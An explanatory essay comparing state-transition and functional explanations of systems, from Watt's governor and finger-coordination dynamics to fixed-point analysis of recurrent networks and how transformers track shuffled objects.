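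At a steady angle, velocity and acceleration are both zero, so the first two terms must cancel. Unless the arms hang straight down, this gives cos θ = g/(l(nω)²). Arms 20 centimetres long stay down until the spindle reaches 7 radians per second. They settle at about 53° at 9 radians per second, 61° at 10 and 66° at 11.

This equation treats the engine's speed as given. A second equation, which van Gelder left schematic, makes the change in ω depend partly on the valve setting, which in turn depends on θ. Together the equations are a state-transition explanation with continuous states. The state consists of θ, its rate of change and ω, much as the state of Ashby's pendulum had to include velocity as well as angle. Given the current state, the equations determine the state a moment later, however short the interval.

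For contrast, van Gelder imagined a governor that computes. It measures the flywheel's speed and compares it with the desired speed. If they differ, it measures the steam pressure, calculates the change in pressure needed, calculates the valve adjustment needed to produce that change, makes the adjustment and starts again. An engineer could give each task to a separate module. Watt's governor has no such sequence, because the arms move the valve all the time that the engine is moving the arms. Van Gelder concluded that this continuous mutual influence explains how the governor works, and that a division into computing steps doesn't. He also denied that the arms' angle represents the engine's speed, because he thought the relationship between them was too subtle to be called representation.

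### Three parts and two equations

In the best-known reply, *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, Bechtel agreed that the governor doesn't work in a sequence of steps, but pointed out that its parts still do different jobs by different physical principles.

| Part | What it responds to | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Spindle and arms | Speed of the flywheel | An angle that depends on the speed |
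| Linkage and valve | Angle of the arms | A flow of steam that depends on the angle |
| Engine and flywheel | Steam and load | A speed that depends on both |

The flywheel's speed can't move a valve directly, so Watt added the arms to turn that speed into a motion that can. This is a functional explanation, and it's hard to see how anyone could understand the governor without it.

Bechtel's other example is fermentation. Biochemists usually draw it as a chain of reactions from sugar to alcohol, but some of the reactions use up substances that others produce. Drawing those connections as closed loops turns the chain into a network in which many reactions regulate one another at once. The enzymes still have separate functions, so a system can be explained by its parts even when they don't operate in sequence.

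Van Gelder also objected that the angle doesn't reliably match the speed, because the arms take time to move. Except when everything is steady, their angle corresponds to a slightly earlier speed. Bechtel replied that something can stand in for a quantity while lagging behind it. That seems right, and the same goes for functions, since a thermometer that takes a minute to respond still measures temperature.

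Van Gelder's own equations also count against a sharp contrast between dynamics and parts. He introduced the first equation by imagining the governor disconnected from the valve, so that the engine's speed no longer depends on the arms. That equation therefore describes one part in isolation. The gearing n, the length l and the friction r are properties of particular pieces of metal. An engineer who knows the parts can write down the equations, just as one can work out a counter's state table from its components. Here too, one cannot infer the parts from the equations, because an electronic circuit could obey the same equations with a voltage in place of the angle.

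But the equations show how the engine's speed will change over time, which the list of parts does not. Some engines with governors "hunted", meaning their speed kept swinging above and below the intended value. In 1868 James Clerk Maxwell worked out when this happens, which depends on quantities such as friction. An engine that hunts can have the same parts, with the same functions, as one that settles at a steady speed. The equations also show that the governor doesn't hold the speed exactly constant. A heavier load needs more steam, so the valve must stay further open. This requires the arms to stay lower, which they do only if the engine runs a little slower.

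But if a pin falls out of the linkage and the engine races, the parts list shows where to look. The two explanations of the governor therefore answer different questions, although they draw on many of the same facts. Van Gelder was right that a list of computing steps would misdescribe the device, but he was wrong if he thought that a system without steps can't have components with separate functions.

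Some dynamical equations really don't refer to parts. People who wag both index fingers slowly can move them either in phase or in opposite phases. As they speed up, the second pattern breaks down and only the first remains. Haken, Kelso and Bunz described this in 1985 with an equation for the relative phase φ:

dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

A small disturbance to the opposite-phase pattern dies away if b is more than a quarter of a, and grows if b is less than that. The ratio of b to a is smaller when the fingers move faster. The equation predicts when people will switch, but φ describes the relation between the fingers rather than either finger alone, and a and b don't represent parts of the nervous system.

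Zednik (2011) describes how philosophers came to treat dynamical explanations as appeals to laws rather than to mechanisms. He thought this too simple, because some dynamical models divide a system into parts and activities, although others, such as the model of finger movements, don't. Bechtel made a similar distinction and considered the two kinds complementary. An accurate law of finger movements is useful before anyone looks for the mechanism, if only because it keeps researchers from trying to explain movements that don't occur.

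### Fixed points in a recurrent network

A recurrent neural network also has continuous states. At each step of a sequence, its new activations h′ depend on the current input x and its previous activations h, so that h′ = f(h, x). Here f is a transition function, and anyone with the network's weights can calculate it exactly. But h may consist of hundreds of numbers, and it is hard to tell from the formula alone what the network will do.

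One way to summarise such a system is to find its *fixed points*, the states that it would stay in if the input didn't change. A network with a single unit is enough to show the idea:

h′ = tanh(2h + x)

The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. With no input, h has three fixed points, at 0 and at about 0.96 and −0.96. Near 0, each step roughly doubles any deviation, so h soon moves away. Near the other two, each step shrinks a deviation to about a sixth of its size, so h returns. The unit can therefore store one bit. If h starts at 0.96, an input of −3 for one step takes it to −0.80, and it then settles at −0.96.

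A table with two states, "high" and "low", describes this accurately only if the unit has time to settle between inputs. A single weaker input of −1 takes the unit from 0.96 to 0.72, and it then climbs back, so in the table a weak input leaves "high" unchanged. But if three weak inputs arrive in succession, the unit goes from 0.96 to 0.72, 0.42 and −0.16, and then falls to −0.96, whereas the table predicts that it will stay high.

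David Sussillo and Omri Barak (2013), in *Opening the Black Box*, showed how to apply this kind of analysis to large networks. For a network that moves in steps, their method amounts to defining

q(h) = ½ |f(h, x) − h|²,

where x is held constant. This is half the squared distance that the network would move in one step. A computer starts from many states that the network visits and repeatedly adjusts each one to make q smaller. Where q reaches zero, it has found a fixed point. Where q is small but not zero, it may have found a *slow point*, where the network lingers. The researcher then approximates the network near each point h* by a linear rule,

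h* + d → h* + Jd,

where d is a small deviation and J is a matrix. The eigenvalues of J show which deviations shrink, which grow and which persist. At a *saddle point*, deviations shrink in some directions and grow in others.

One of Sussillo and Barak's networks had three inputs, which sent occasional positive or negative pulses, and three outputs, each of which had to hold the sign of the latest pulse on its own input. They found eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of signs, arranged like the corners of a cube. Between them were saddle points, which the network passed near as it moved from one corner to another. The analysis therefore produces a state table with eight states, and also shows the path the network takes between them, which a table omits.

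The cube makes it natural to describe the network as three one-bit memories. These memories are directions in the space of activations, and the analysis doesn't require each to have its own units. A single unit's activity may depend on all three bits. Removing that unit might impair all three memories, and we couldn't predict how much from the eight-state table.

### A decision that depends on context

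In *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (2013), Valerio Mante, Sussillo and colleagues used fixed points to explain a harder task. Monkeys watched a cloud of moving, coloured dots. A cue told them whether to report the dots' main direction or colour, and they answered by looking at one of two targets. The monkeys had to add up evidence of one kind while ignoring the other. Mante and colleagues recorded from neurons in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex and trained a recurrent network to do the same task.

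The fixed points suggested that the irrelevant evidence reached the units that make the decision, rather than being blocked earlier. In each context, the network had a line of points at which it was nearly stable. Its position along the line recorded the evidence so far, and the ends of the line corresponded to the two choices. A burst of evidence of either kind pushed the network off the line. It then drifted back, and the context determined whether it returned to the same place.

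Two numbers are enough to reproduce this effect. Let p be the position along the line and s the distance from it. Suppose that motion to the right adds 1 to p and 1 to s, while red dots add 1 to p and subtract 1 from s. After that, the network follows one of two rules:

- When motion matters, p′ = p + s/2 and s′ = s/2.
- When colour matters, p′ = p − s/2 and s′ = s/2.

| Context and evidence | Just after the evidence | One step later | Eventually |
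|---|---|---|---|
| Motion matters, motion arrives | p = 1, s = 1 | p = 1.5, s = 0.5 | p = 2, s = 0 |
| Motion matters, colour arrives | p = 1, s = −1 | p = 0.5, s = −0.5 | p = 0, s = 0 |
| Colour matters, motion arrives | p = 1, s = 1 | p = 0.5, s = 0.5 | p = 0, s = 0 |
| Colour matters, colour arrives | p = 1, s = −1 | p = 1.5, s = −0.5 | p = 2, s = 0 |

The evidence enters the same way in both contexts, and only the return to the line differs. The eventual movement along the line is the dot product of the push with a *selection vector*, which here is (1, 1) when motion matters and (1, −1) when colour matters. The irrelevant push is at right angles to the selection vector, so it has no lasting effect.

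This is a satisfying explanation, and a state-transition one. It doesn't mention any part that ignores colour. It also doesn't specify which connections make the network return to the line at a different angle in each context. Many sets of connections would produce the same two rules.

### Neurons and spaces

Neuroscientists disagree about how much this omission matters. In *Two Views on the Cognitive Brain* (2021), David Barack and John Krakauer distinguished two positions. On the *Sherringtonian* view, named after the physiologist Charles Sherrington, one explains a capacity by identifying particular neurons, their connections and what each contributes. On the *Hopfieldian* view, named after the physicist John Hopfield, one explains it by describing the space of possible activity patterns across a population of neurons and how the brain moves through that space. Individual neurons matter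 mainly because they realise the space. Barack and Krakauer favoured the Hopfieldian view for cognition, while accepting that circuits of neurons can explain simpler behaviour such as reflexes.

These views correspond fairly closely to functional and state-transition explanation, at least when the functional explanation treats neurons as the parts. The behaviour of prefrontal neurons is one point in favour of the Hopfieldian view. Hu and colleagues note that researchers could still read a task's variables from the population's activity after leaving out every neuron that responded selectively to one of them. An explanation that assigned each variable to its own neurons would not have accounted for this.

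But describing a system's activity as a path through a space can also obscure how the system is organised. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice that had to remember which movement to make after a delay. During the delay, neurons in a motor area on both sides of the brain were active in a way that predicted the movement. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity was disrupted but soon recovered, which in purely dynamical terms looks like a system returning to a stable path by itself. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover by the end of the delay. So each side could maintain the plan and restore it in the other. The two sides are components with a partly redundant function, which the experimenters discovered by interfering with them separately.

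A direction in a network's activity space might also count as a component. Bechtel suggested something like this about a recurrent network that the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman trained to predict the next word in a sentence. After "boys who Mary chases", the network correctly predicted a plural verb. Information about grammatical number was spread across its 70 hidden units. Elman used principal components analysis, which finds the directions in which activity varies most, to show where the network's activity differed between sentences such as "boys hear boy" and "boy hears boys". Bechtel regarded this as the usual practice of dividing a task and locating its pieces, even though no single component handled agreement.

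To join the two views, Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, developed a model in which such directions are the nodes of a small circuit. If z is the activity of the few nodes and y that of the many units, then

y ≈ Qz,

where each column of Q is a pattern of activity across the units. The nodes excite and inhibit each other through connections of their own, and also have to produce the correct choice. A computer fits the patterns and the connections together. This is an important difference from simply looking for directions that correlate with motion, colour or context, because the model also has to explain how activity in one direction causes activity in another.

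Langdon and Engel applied the method to recurrent networks that had learned a context-dependent decision task like the monkeys'. In the circuits they found, the context nodes inhibit the node for whichever evidence is irrelevant. Strengthening or weakening a connection between two nodes corresponds to a small, patterned change to the connections among all the network's units, so they could use the circuit to predict how each such change would affect the network's choices. They made these changes in the full networks and saw the predicted effects. They also found similar suppression of irrelevant evidence in recordings from monkeys' prefrontal cortex.

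This appears to conflict with the earlier explanation, in which irrelevant evidence enters the network in full and fades as the network returns to the line. Both could be right about artificial networks, since different networks can learn the same task in different ways. A network's final choices wouldn't show which explanation fits it, but an experimenter could present a brief burst of irrelevant evidence and measure how the network's state changes. With strong suppression, the burst should hardly move the state, whereas in the two-number example it moves p by 1 before the effect fades.

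A latent circuit is a functional explanation, but its components overlap. One unit may contribute to several nodes, so damage to that unit would affect all of them. To alter just one connection in the circuit, the experimenters instead spread their changes over the whole network. This is easy in an artificial network, where one can edit every weight, but much harder in a brain.

### Reading an automaton off a trained network

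Giles, Omlin and others extracted automata from recurrent networks in the 1990s, long before these studies. In *Learning and Extracting Finite State Automata with Second-Order Recurrent Neural Networks* (1992), Lee Giles and colleagues trained networks to decide whether strings of 0s and 1s obeyed simple rules. To extract an automaton, they divided each unit's range of activity into a few equal intervals. Each combination of intervals formed a cell, so three units with two intervals each would give 2³ = 8 cells. They then fed in strings, noted which cell led to which, treated the cells as states and merged any that were indistinguishable.

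The extracted automata sometimes classified long, unfamiliar strings better than the networks they came from. This is plausible because small errors in a network's activations can build up over a long string, whereas an automaton's state is always exact. The automaton described what the network would do if these errors did not build up, so it was not a fully accurate description of the network.

Such a method can fail on the single unit above. If the only cells are "above 0" and "below 0", a weak input sometimes leaves the unit in the upper cell and sometimes moves it to the lower one. In the terms of Hartmanis and Stearns, the transitions don't respect the partition. Finer cells can help, since eight equal intervals put 0.96, 0.72, 0.42 and −0.16 in different cells. But eight intervals for each of three units make 512 cells, and a network of 100 units has about 10³⁰ cells even with two intervals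 each.

The grid is built from individual units, but the automaton derived from it doesn't preserve information about them. After the merging, a state may include cells in which quite different units are active. The table doesn't show whether one unit stores the relevant bit or all of them do.

A small network from research on artificial life illustrates the same point with fewer units. In *The Dynamics of Associative Learning in Evolved Model Circuits*, Phattanasri, Chiel and Beer (2007) used simulated evolution to produce agents that learned which of two smells went with edible food and adjusted when the association sometimes reversed. The simplest successful agents had three neurons. When they recorded the neurons' activity at the end of each smell and each reward or punishment, the recordings fell into clusters. Treating the clusters as states gave an automaton with two cycles, one for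 each association, and a punishment moved the agent from one cycle to the other.

This automaton is less arbitrary than Putnam's grouping of a rock's states. The researchers also held each input constant and found the stable states the neurons were approaching, and the automaton's transitions follow the movement from one of these states to another. But it covers only the moments they recorded and the usual inputs, and they described it as a summary of the circuit's normal operation. The table has no row for a smell that never goes away, although the three neurons respond to one in a definite way. It also doesn't show what each neuron contributes to remembering the association.

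#### Asking the network questions

In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2018), Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav avoided fine grids by adapting an algorithm for learning automata from a teacher. The learner asks whether particular strings are acceptable and eventually proposes an automaton. The teacher must either accept it or give a string that it misclassifies. A trained network can easily classify single strings, but it can't check a whole automaton. So Weiss and colleagues compared each proposal with a second, rough automaton, made by dividing the network's activations into a few regions. When the two automata disagreed about a string, the researchers ran the network on it. If the proposal was wrong, the string became the learner's counterexample; otherwise the regions were too coarse, and the researchers split one.

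The method found short strings that networks misclassified despite making no errors on their training or test data. Finding these strings did not require knowing which units caused the errors.

When a network had learned to recognise balanced brackets, the method produced a series of automata that handled increasingly deep nesting. No finite automaton can handle every depth, for the same reason that none can check whether a box's "up" and "down" buttons have been pressed equally often. An automaton that handles ten levels needs a separate state for each. The network might do the same job with one unit whose activity rises at each opening bracket and falls at each closing one, but a list of ten states would not show this. Barez and colleagues mention studies that found single units in recurrent networks that tracked brackets, quotation marks or the length of a line.

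The target is always the smallest automaton that reproduces the network's behaviour, so the table also omits any state that the network keeps but never uses.

#### Several states in one

In *Representing Formal Languages*, Joshua Michalenko and colleagues (2019) trained recurrent networks on languages whose smallest automata they knew. They then trained decoders, much like probes, to read the automaton's current state from the network's activations. The decoders often failed to separate all the states, but they did much better when the researchers merged small groups of states into "superstates". Many of these groups had a simple interpretation.

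Merging states into superstates produces a deterministic automaton only if, for each input, all the states in a group move to the same next group. The odd and even states of a counter modulo 6 meet this condition because each count switches between odd and even. Otherwise, the next superstate depends on differences between states that the superstates leave out.

A network that always answers correctly must keep all the states of the smallest automaton distinct, even if a simple decoder can't tell them apart. So if the decoder scores poorly, either the network makes mistakes or it stores the distinctions in a form the decoder can't read. The superstates don't show which units store these distinctions.

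### Random switching without separate stable states

A network can emulate an automaton without having a separate stable point, like a corner of the cube, for each state. Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) found such networks in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*. A *hidden Markov model* is a random process that moves between hidden states and produces a visible output at each step, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. The simplest model in the paper had two hidden states and three outputs.

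| Hidden state | Stay | Switch | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 5% | 99% | 1% | 0% |
| B | 95% | 5% | 0% | 1% | 99% |

A typical sequence has a long run of 1s, then a long run of 3s, with an occasional 2. Torre and colleagues trained recurrent networks to produce such sequences. The networks' only input was random noise, which they had to turn into the right kind of switching. Since no single sequence is correct, the training compared batches of sequences instead of individual outputs. The networks matched the model on how often each output occurred, how often one output followed another, how often the output changed, and an overall measure of the distance between sequences.

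When Torre and colleagues switched the noise off, the network settled at the same single fixed point from every starting point. It did not have the two stable fixed points one might expect, one for A and one for B, with noise occasionally moving the network between them. With the noise on, the network moved around a closed loop, always in the same direction. The noise pushed its activity outwards and the connections between units pulled it back. The size of the loop grew in proportion to the variance of the noise.

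The loop has slow regions, each of which favours a different output. Torre and colleagues mapped it by starting the network from many places and measuring the average number of steps before the favoured output changed. In the slow regions, the change took more than 8 steps. Downstream of each was a "kick-zone", where the change took between 2 and 8 steps, and from there the network moved quickly to the next slow region. Standard fixed-point analysis had limited use because the network's only fixed point was the one it approached without noise.

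A two-state table with the right probabilities predicts the outputs well, but it omits at least two things about the network. In the hidden Markov model, the chance of switching is 5% at every step, so the average wait is 20 steps however long the process has been in its current state. In the network, a change comes much sooner from a kick-zone than from the middle of a slow region, so the network's position contains information about timing that the model's states lack. The outputs can still look right because noise makes the arrival at a kick-zone hard to predict. The table also omits the noise itself, so it can't show that the loop shrinks as the noise is reduced, or that switching stops without any noise.

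Counting a network's slow regions can also give the wrong number of hidden states. Torre and colleagues used chains of three, four and five hidden states, in which the mixture of outputs changes gradually from one end to the other. The networks still developed only two slow regions, and they produced the intermediate mixtures by changing the angle between the plane of the loop and the directions from which they read their outputs. As X remarks, a process with discrete states can give rise to continuous states in the network that learns it.

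Torre and colleagues also traced the switching between states to a small set of "kick neurons", which start each transition, and to other groups of units that accumulate noise and drive the kick neurons. They confirmed these roles by intervening on the units. This is a functional explanation of what makes the network move from one slow region to another. One couldn't derive it from the hidden Markov model, or even from the shape of the loop, since both would be the same if different units started the transitions.

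Networks that imitated more complicated processes combined several loops. When the process had three hidden states, each of which could lead to either of the others, the network had three loops, one for each pair of slow regions. Torre and colleagues describe them as three uses of the same building block. Whether the loops are also three separate parts of the network depends on how far they share units. If silencing the kick neurons for one pair stopped the switching between those two regions without affecting the other pairs, it would be reasonable to count three mechanisms. If it disturbed the switching between all three pairs, the three loops in the network's state space would come from a single mechanism.

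## Transformers that track shuffled objects

A recurrent network passes through a series of states as it reads a sequence. A transformer processes all the positions at once, layer by layer, and each layer can use what the previous layer computed at the same position or any earlier one. A state table shows which state follows which, so it is less obvious how it could explain a network that doesn't read its inputs one at a time.

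Researchers have tested this with a version of the shell game. A network reads a series of shuffles and reports the order of the objects after each one. The possible orders are the states, and the shuffles are the inputs. Three objects have 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 orders, and five have 120. There are as many shuffles as orders, so the transition table has 6 × 6 = 36 entries for three objects and 14,400 for five. The rules of the game determine this table, so nobody needs to extract it from a network. The open question is what happens inside a network that gives the right answers.

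### Four shuffles, worked out in two ways

Suppose that three objects start in the order ABC, and four shuffles follow.

- a₀ swaps the first two places.
- a₁ is a rotation, which moves each object one place to the right and the last object to the front.
- a₂ swaps the last two places.
- a₃ swaps the first two places again.

Someone who follows the transition table one step at a time gets ABC → BAC → CBA → CAB → ACB.

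Another method is to combine the shuffles in pairs before applying them. Under a₀ and then a₁, an object in first place moves to second and then third, an object in second place moves to first and back to second, and an object in third place stays there and then moves to first. So a₀ and a₁ together swap the two ends. Similarly, a₂ and a₃ together make a rotation. Swapping the ends of ABC gives CBA, and rotating CBA gives ACB, as before. Both methods give the same result because composing shuffles is *associative*, meaning the grouping doesn't matter: ((a₀a₁)a₂)a₃ = (a₀a₁)(a₂a₃).

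A two-layer transformer can use the second method for all four positions at once. Each layer combines the result at a position with an earlier result.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | a₀ | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ |
| After layer 1 | a₀ | a₀a₁ | a₁a₂ | a₂a₃ |
| After layer 2 | a₀ | a₀a₁ | a₀a₁a₂ | a₀a₁a₂a₃ |

Layer 2 gets the last entry by combining a₀a₁ from position 2 with a₂a₃ from position 4. The network therefore computes the order after the fourth shuffle from the order after the second, not the third. The orders after the third and fourth shuffles first appear in the same layer, so neither can affect the other.

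An experimenter could see this difference by overwriting one of the intermediate orders with ABC.

| Change | Step by step | In pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | Third order CAB, fourth ACB | Third order CAB, fourth ACB |
| Second order becomes ABC | Third order ACB, fourth CAB | Third order CAB, fourth CAB |
| Third order becomes ABC | Fourth order BAC | Fourth order ACB |

The middle row shows the paired method giving the same order before and after a₃, which can't happen in the real game because a₃ always swaps two objects. The transition table lists the orders in the right sequence for both methods, but its arrows don't represent causes in a network that uses the paired method.

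### How few layers are enough

Liu and colleagues asked how many layers a transformer needs to simulate an automaton over T inputs. The transformer could imitate a recurrent network by using one layer for each transition, but 100 inputs would require 100 layers. A very wide network could store the answer to every possible sequence, but even with three objects there are 6¹⁰⁰ sequences of 100 shuffles. They therefore looked for *shortcuts*, solutions whose depth grows more slowly than T and whose width stays reasonable.

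They proved that every finite automaton has a shortcut with a depth of order log T. Their proof applies the method in the example to any transition function. Each input defines a map from the current state to the next. In the drinks machine, a nickel swaps S1 and S2, and a dime sends both to S1. A nickel followed by a dime therefore sends both states to S1, while a dime followed by a nickel sends both to S2. A network can combine these maps without first computing which state the machine is in. Each layer doubles the number of inputs that a map covers, so seven layers are enough for 2⁷ = 128 inputs.

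For some automata, the depth needed doesn't grow with T. An attention head can concentrate on one position, as the paired method requires, or average over many. By averaging, a single layer can determine whether a sequence contains an odd number of 1s. Attention finds the proportion of 1s, which gives their number, and the rest of the layer works out whether that number is odd. Using the Krohn–Rhodes theorem, Liu and colleagues showed that a constant depth is enough for every *solvable* automaton, meaning one that a cascade of counters and resettable memories can simulate. But the width in their proof can be enormous, because it depends on an exponential of an exponential of the number of states.

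The shuffles of three objects form a solvable group, and *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) outlines a method for tracking them that needs only two counts. Every shuffle of three objects consists of some number of rotations, possibly followed by a swap of the first two places. In the example, a₀ and a₃ are plain swaps, a₁ is one rotation, and a₂ is one rotation and then a swap. Moving a rotation from after a swap to before it reverses the rotation's direction, so a rotation counts as −1 if an odd number of swaps came before it. Both rotations in the example come after exactly one swap, so they total −2, or 1 modulo 3. There are three swaps, an odd number, so one remains. One rotation and one swap take ABC to CAB and then to ACB. This calculation gives the order after the fourth shuffle without using the orders after the first three.

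Five is the smallest number of objects whose permutations form a non-solvable group. Liu and colleagues proved that no transformer of constant depth can track five shuffled objects over arbitrarily long sequences if its width is at most polynomial in the sequence length T, its numerical precision is of order log T, and the complexity classes TC⁰ and NC¹ differ.

### Do TC⁰ and NC¹ differ?

*NC¹* contains the problems that circuits of ordinary two-input logic gates can solve with a depth proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. *TC⁰* contains those that circuits of a fixed depth and reasonable size can solve if each gate can also check whether at least a certain number of its inputs are 1. Every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹. Researchers expect that some problems in NC¹ are not in TC⁰, but nobody has proved it.

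David Barrington showed in 1986 that one can turn any problem in NC¹ into the problem of tracking five shuffled objects. The transformers in the theorem can solve only problems in TC⁰. If one of them could track five shuffled objects, every problem in NC¹ would also be in TC⁰, and the two classes would be the same.

*TC0 wires*, an entry in an online collection of open problems, listed the question as open on 10 August 2026. According to the entry, Impagliazzo, Paturi and Saks proved in 1997 that a TC⁰ circuit of depth d needs at least n^(1 + c^(−d)) wires, with c about 2.41, to determine whether n bits contain an odd number of 1s. Chen and Tell showed in 2019 that a bound of the same form would separate the classes if it held for every c above 1 and for a problem as hard as tracking five objects.

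AI systems have settled several famous problems in complexity theory since August, so information from that month may be out of date. In November 2026 Anthropic published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a statement about circuits that add and multiply numbers. But the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof doesn't provide a technique for separating traditional complexity classes. TC⁰ and NC¹ are traditional classes. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026), which tests models released in September 2026, still treats TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ as an assumption. The question therefore still appears to be open, and the limit on transformers remains conditional.

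The limit also matters little for sequences of a fixed length. Seven rounds of pairing are enough for 100 shuffles of five objects, and even small language models have more layers than that. Researchers have to look inside a network to find out which method it has learned.

### Predictions for four algorithms

Li and colleagues generated a million different sequences of 100 shuffles for three objects and another million for five. They trained language models to give the objects' order after every shuffle, using 90% of the sequences for training and keeping the rest for analysis. Most of their experiments started from Pythia-160M, a 12-layer model that had already learned to predict ordinary text. They also used other Pythia and GPT-2 models, some pretrained on text and some with random initial weights.

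They considered four algorithms that a transformer might use.

- The *sequential* algorithm applies one more shuffle in each layer, as in a step-by-step reading of the transition table.
- The *parallel* algorithm finds the order in a fixed number of layers, as the method with two counts does for three objects.
- The *associative* algorithm combines shuffles in pairs, then combines the pairs, and so on.
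- The *parity-associative* algorithm first finds the order's *parity*, which is whether it takes an odd or even number of swaps to produce, and then works out the rest associatively.

They then derived what two kinds of test should show for each algorithm. One was a form of activation patching. The experimenter takes a sequence and makes a corrupted copy with a different first shuffle, so that the final order is different too. The network runs on the corrupted copy, but at one layer the experimenter replaces the activations at the first k positions with those from the original. The question is how large k must be for the network to give the original answer. With eight shuffles, the sequential and associative algorithms make these predictions:

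| Algorithm | At the input | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
| Associative | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 |

In the sequential algorithm, information about the first shuffle moves one position along the sequence per layer, while in the associative algorithm the distance doubles with each layer. In the parallel algorithm, restoring the first position is enough until the network has combined the whole sequence. After that, the experimenter must restore every position.

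If the two final orders have the same parity, the parity-associative algorithm should give results that look like the associative algorithm's. If their parities differ, restoring part of the sequence after the network has computed the parity should recover everything about the order except its parity, which should stay wrong.

The other test used linear probes to read the current order from the activations at each position. After six layers, a probe on a sequential network should find the right order at about 6 of 100 positions, while a probe on an associative network should find it at about 2⁶ = 64. In a parity-associative network, a probe for parity should succeed at every position after a few layers, well before a probe for the full order does.

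### The two algorithms that networks learned

The patching results fell into two broad groups, one matching the associative algorithm and the other the parity-associative algorithm. Both groups appeared with three objects and with five, and even when training runs differed only in the order of the data. Probing and patching always put a network in the same group. Li and colleagues found no evidence of the sequential algorithm or of a fully parallel one.

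The sequential result is unsurprising given depth alone, because a 12-layer network that handled one shuffle per layer would get no further than the thirteenth order. But depth doesn't explain why the networks tracking three objects used parallel counting only to find the parity, when they could in principle have found the whole order that way.

Li and colleagues also examined the attention heads. A network can find the parity of an order by counting the odd shuffles, and some early heads in the parity-associative networks attended mainly to those shuffles. For each head, the researchers measured the proportion of sequence lengths at which it gave significantly more attention to odd shuffles than to even ones. The top two heads in a three-object parity-associative network scored 90% and 86%, whereas no head in its associative counterpart scored more than about 3%. In the associative networks,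 the strongest attention links formed a tree, with wider gaps between positions in later layers. The tree also contained redundant and crossing links, which the researchers suspected came from several overlapping trees.

The transition table already shows that a network could track parity separately. The parity of the next order depends only on the current parity and the shuffle, so the partition into odd and even orders has the substitution property that Hartmanis and Stearns defined. The partition by the place of any one object, such as C, also has this property, because the object's next place depends only on its current place and the shuffle. No two orders share both the same parity and the same place for C, so by their theorem the six-state table splits into two independent parts, a two-state part that tracks parity and a three-state part that tracks C's place.

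The parity-associative networks with three objects had something like this structure. When Li and colleagues plotted activations from near the final layer, the six orders lay at the corners of a triangular prism. The three even orders formed one triangular face and the three odd orders formed the other, with each even order paired with an odd one. In one pairing they describe, both orders in each pair have the third object in the same place.

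But the pairing varied from network to network, and not every pairing gives an independent part. There are six ways to pair three even orders with three odd ones. Three of them group the orders by where one particular object is. The other three group them by which object is in one particular place, such as third. A shuffle can send two orders in the same group of this kind to different groups, because the object that arrives in third place depends on what was in the place it came from. So the table doesn't determine how a network will represent the rest of the order.

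Li and colleagues couldn't say exactly how the networks combined the remaining information either. They thought this part was brittle and might rely on memorised cases.

#### What determines the algorithm

Which of the two algorithms a model learned depended partly on chance, but also strongly on the kind of model and its initial weights. About half of the GPT-2 models learned each algorithm, whether or not they were pretrained. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if they were pretrained and the parity-associative one if they started from random weights. Model size made little difference.

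Li and colleagues could also steer which algorithm a network learned. When they first trained a network to predict only the parity of each sequence, it went on to learn the parity-associative algorithm. This worked even on pretrained Pythia models, which otherwise tended to learn the associative algorithm. In another experiment, they first trained new networks to predict the next name in documents made of shuffle names, where certain names tended to occur together. These networks always went on to learn the associative algorithm. Documents of random names had no such effect.

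The two algorithms also developed differently during training. Networks that became parity-associative learned the right parity for all 100 positions before they learned the orders. Associative networks improved on parity and order together, and they generally learned faster and reached a lower error. A researcher can therefore use a network's early mistakes to predict which algorithm it will learn.

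#### Longer sequences

Both kinds of network were almost perfectly accurate on sequences up to about the length of those in training, and then their accuracy fell steeply. Li and colleagues recorded the length at which it dropped below 98%. In associative networks, this length was the same for parity and for the full order. In parity-associative networks, it was longer for parity, so at some lengths these networks still narrowed the order of five objects down to the 60 with the right parity but often picked the wrong one. Associative networks generally handled longer sequences better.

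The difference can appear well before length 100. Li and colleagues trained five GPT-2 models on the first 10 shuffles of each sequence, then 25, 50 and finally 100. All five handled 25 shuffles perfectly. The two that later became associative could already generalize from 25 shuffles to 50, while the three that became parity-associative could not.

The transition table applies to sequences of any length and contains no errors, so it doesn't predict either kind of failure. Someone who adds random mistakes to the table would expect wrong answers of both parities. Predicting that the parity will usually be right requires knowing that the network computes parity separately.

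#### How strong is the evidence?

Li and colleagues describe these patterns as "necessary, but not sufficient" evidence for each algorithm. A network that uses the associative algorithm should show the associative patterns, but so might a network that does something else. For example, several overlapping trees could produce the same doubling as a single tree, but a network with overlapping trees might still give the right answer after someone disabled a link that a single tree would need. Replacing the activations at a whole series of positions also shows how far information has travelled, but not which components moved it.

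The evidence against the sequential algorithm is stronger, because a sequential network could not show the doubling. The evidence that the two groups of networks differ is also convincing, since patching, probing, attention and errors on long sequences all separate them in the same way. The exact calculation within each group is much less certain.

### Which architectures can track which states

Several kinds of recurrent network now compete with transformers as language models, partly because they seem better at tracking states. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark* uses the components in the Krohn–Rhodes theorem to sort state-tracking tasks into four levels, which correspond to ways of changing a variable in a computer program.

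| Level | What can happen to a variable | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R-trivial | It receives a value once | x = 4, never changed |
| Aperiodic | It receives a new value | x = 4, later x = 2 |
| Soluble | Its new value depends on its old one | x = x + 5 |
| General finite | It takes or exchanges values with other variables | x, y = y, x |

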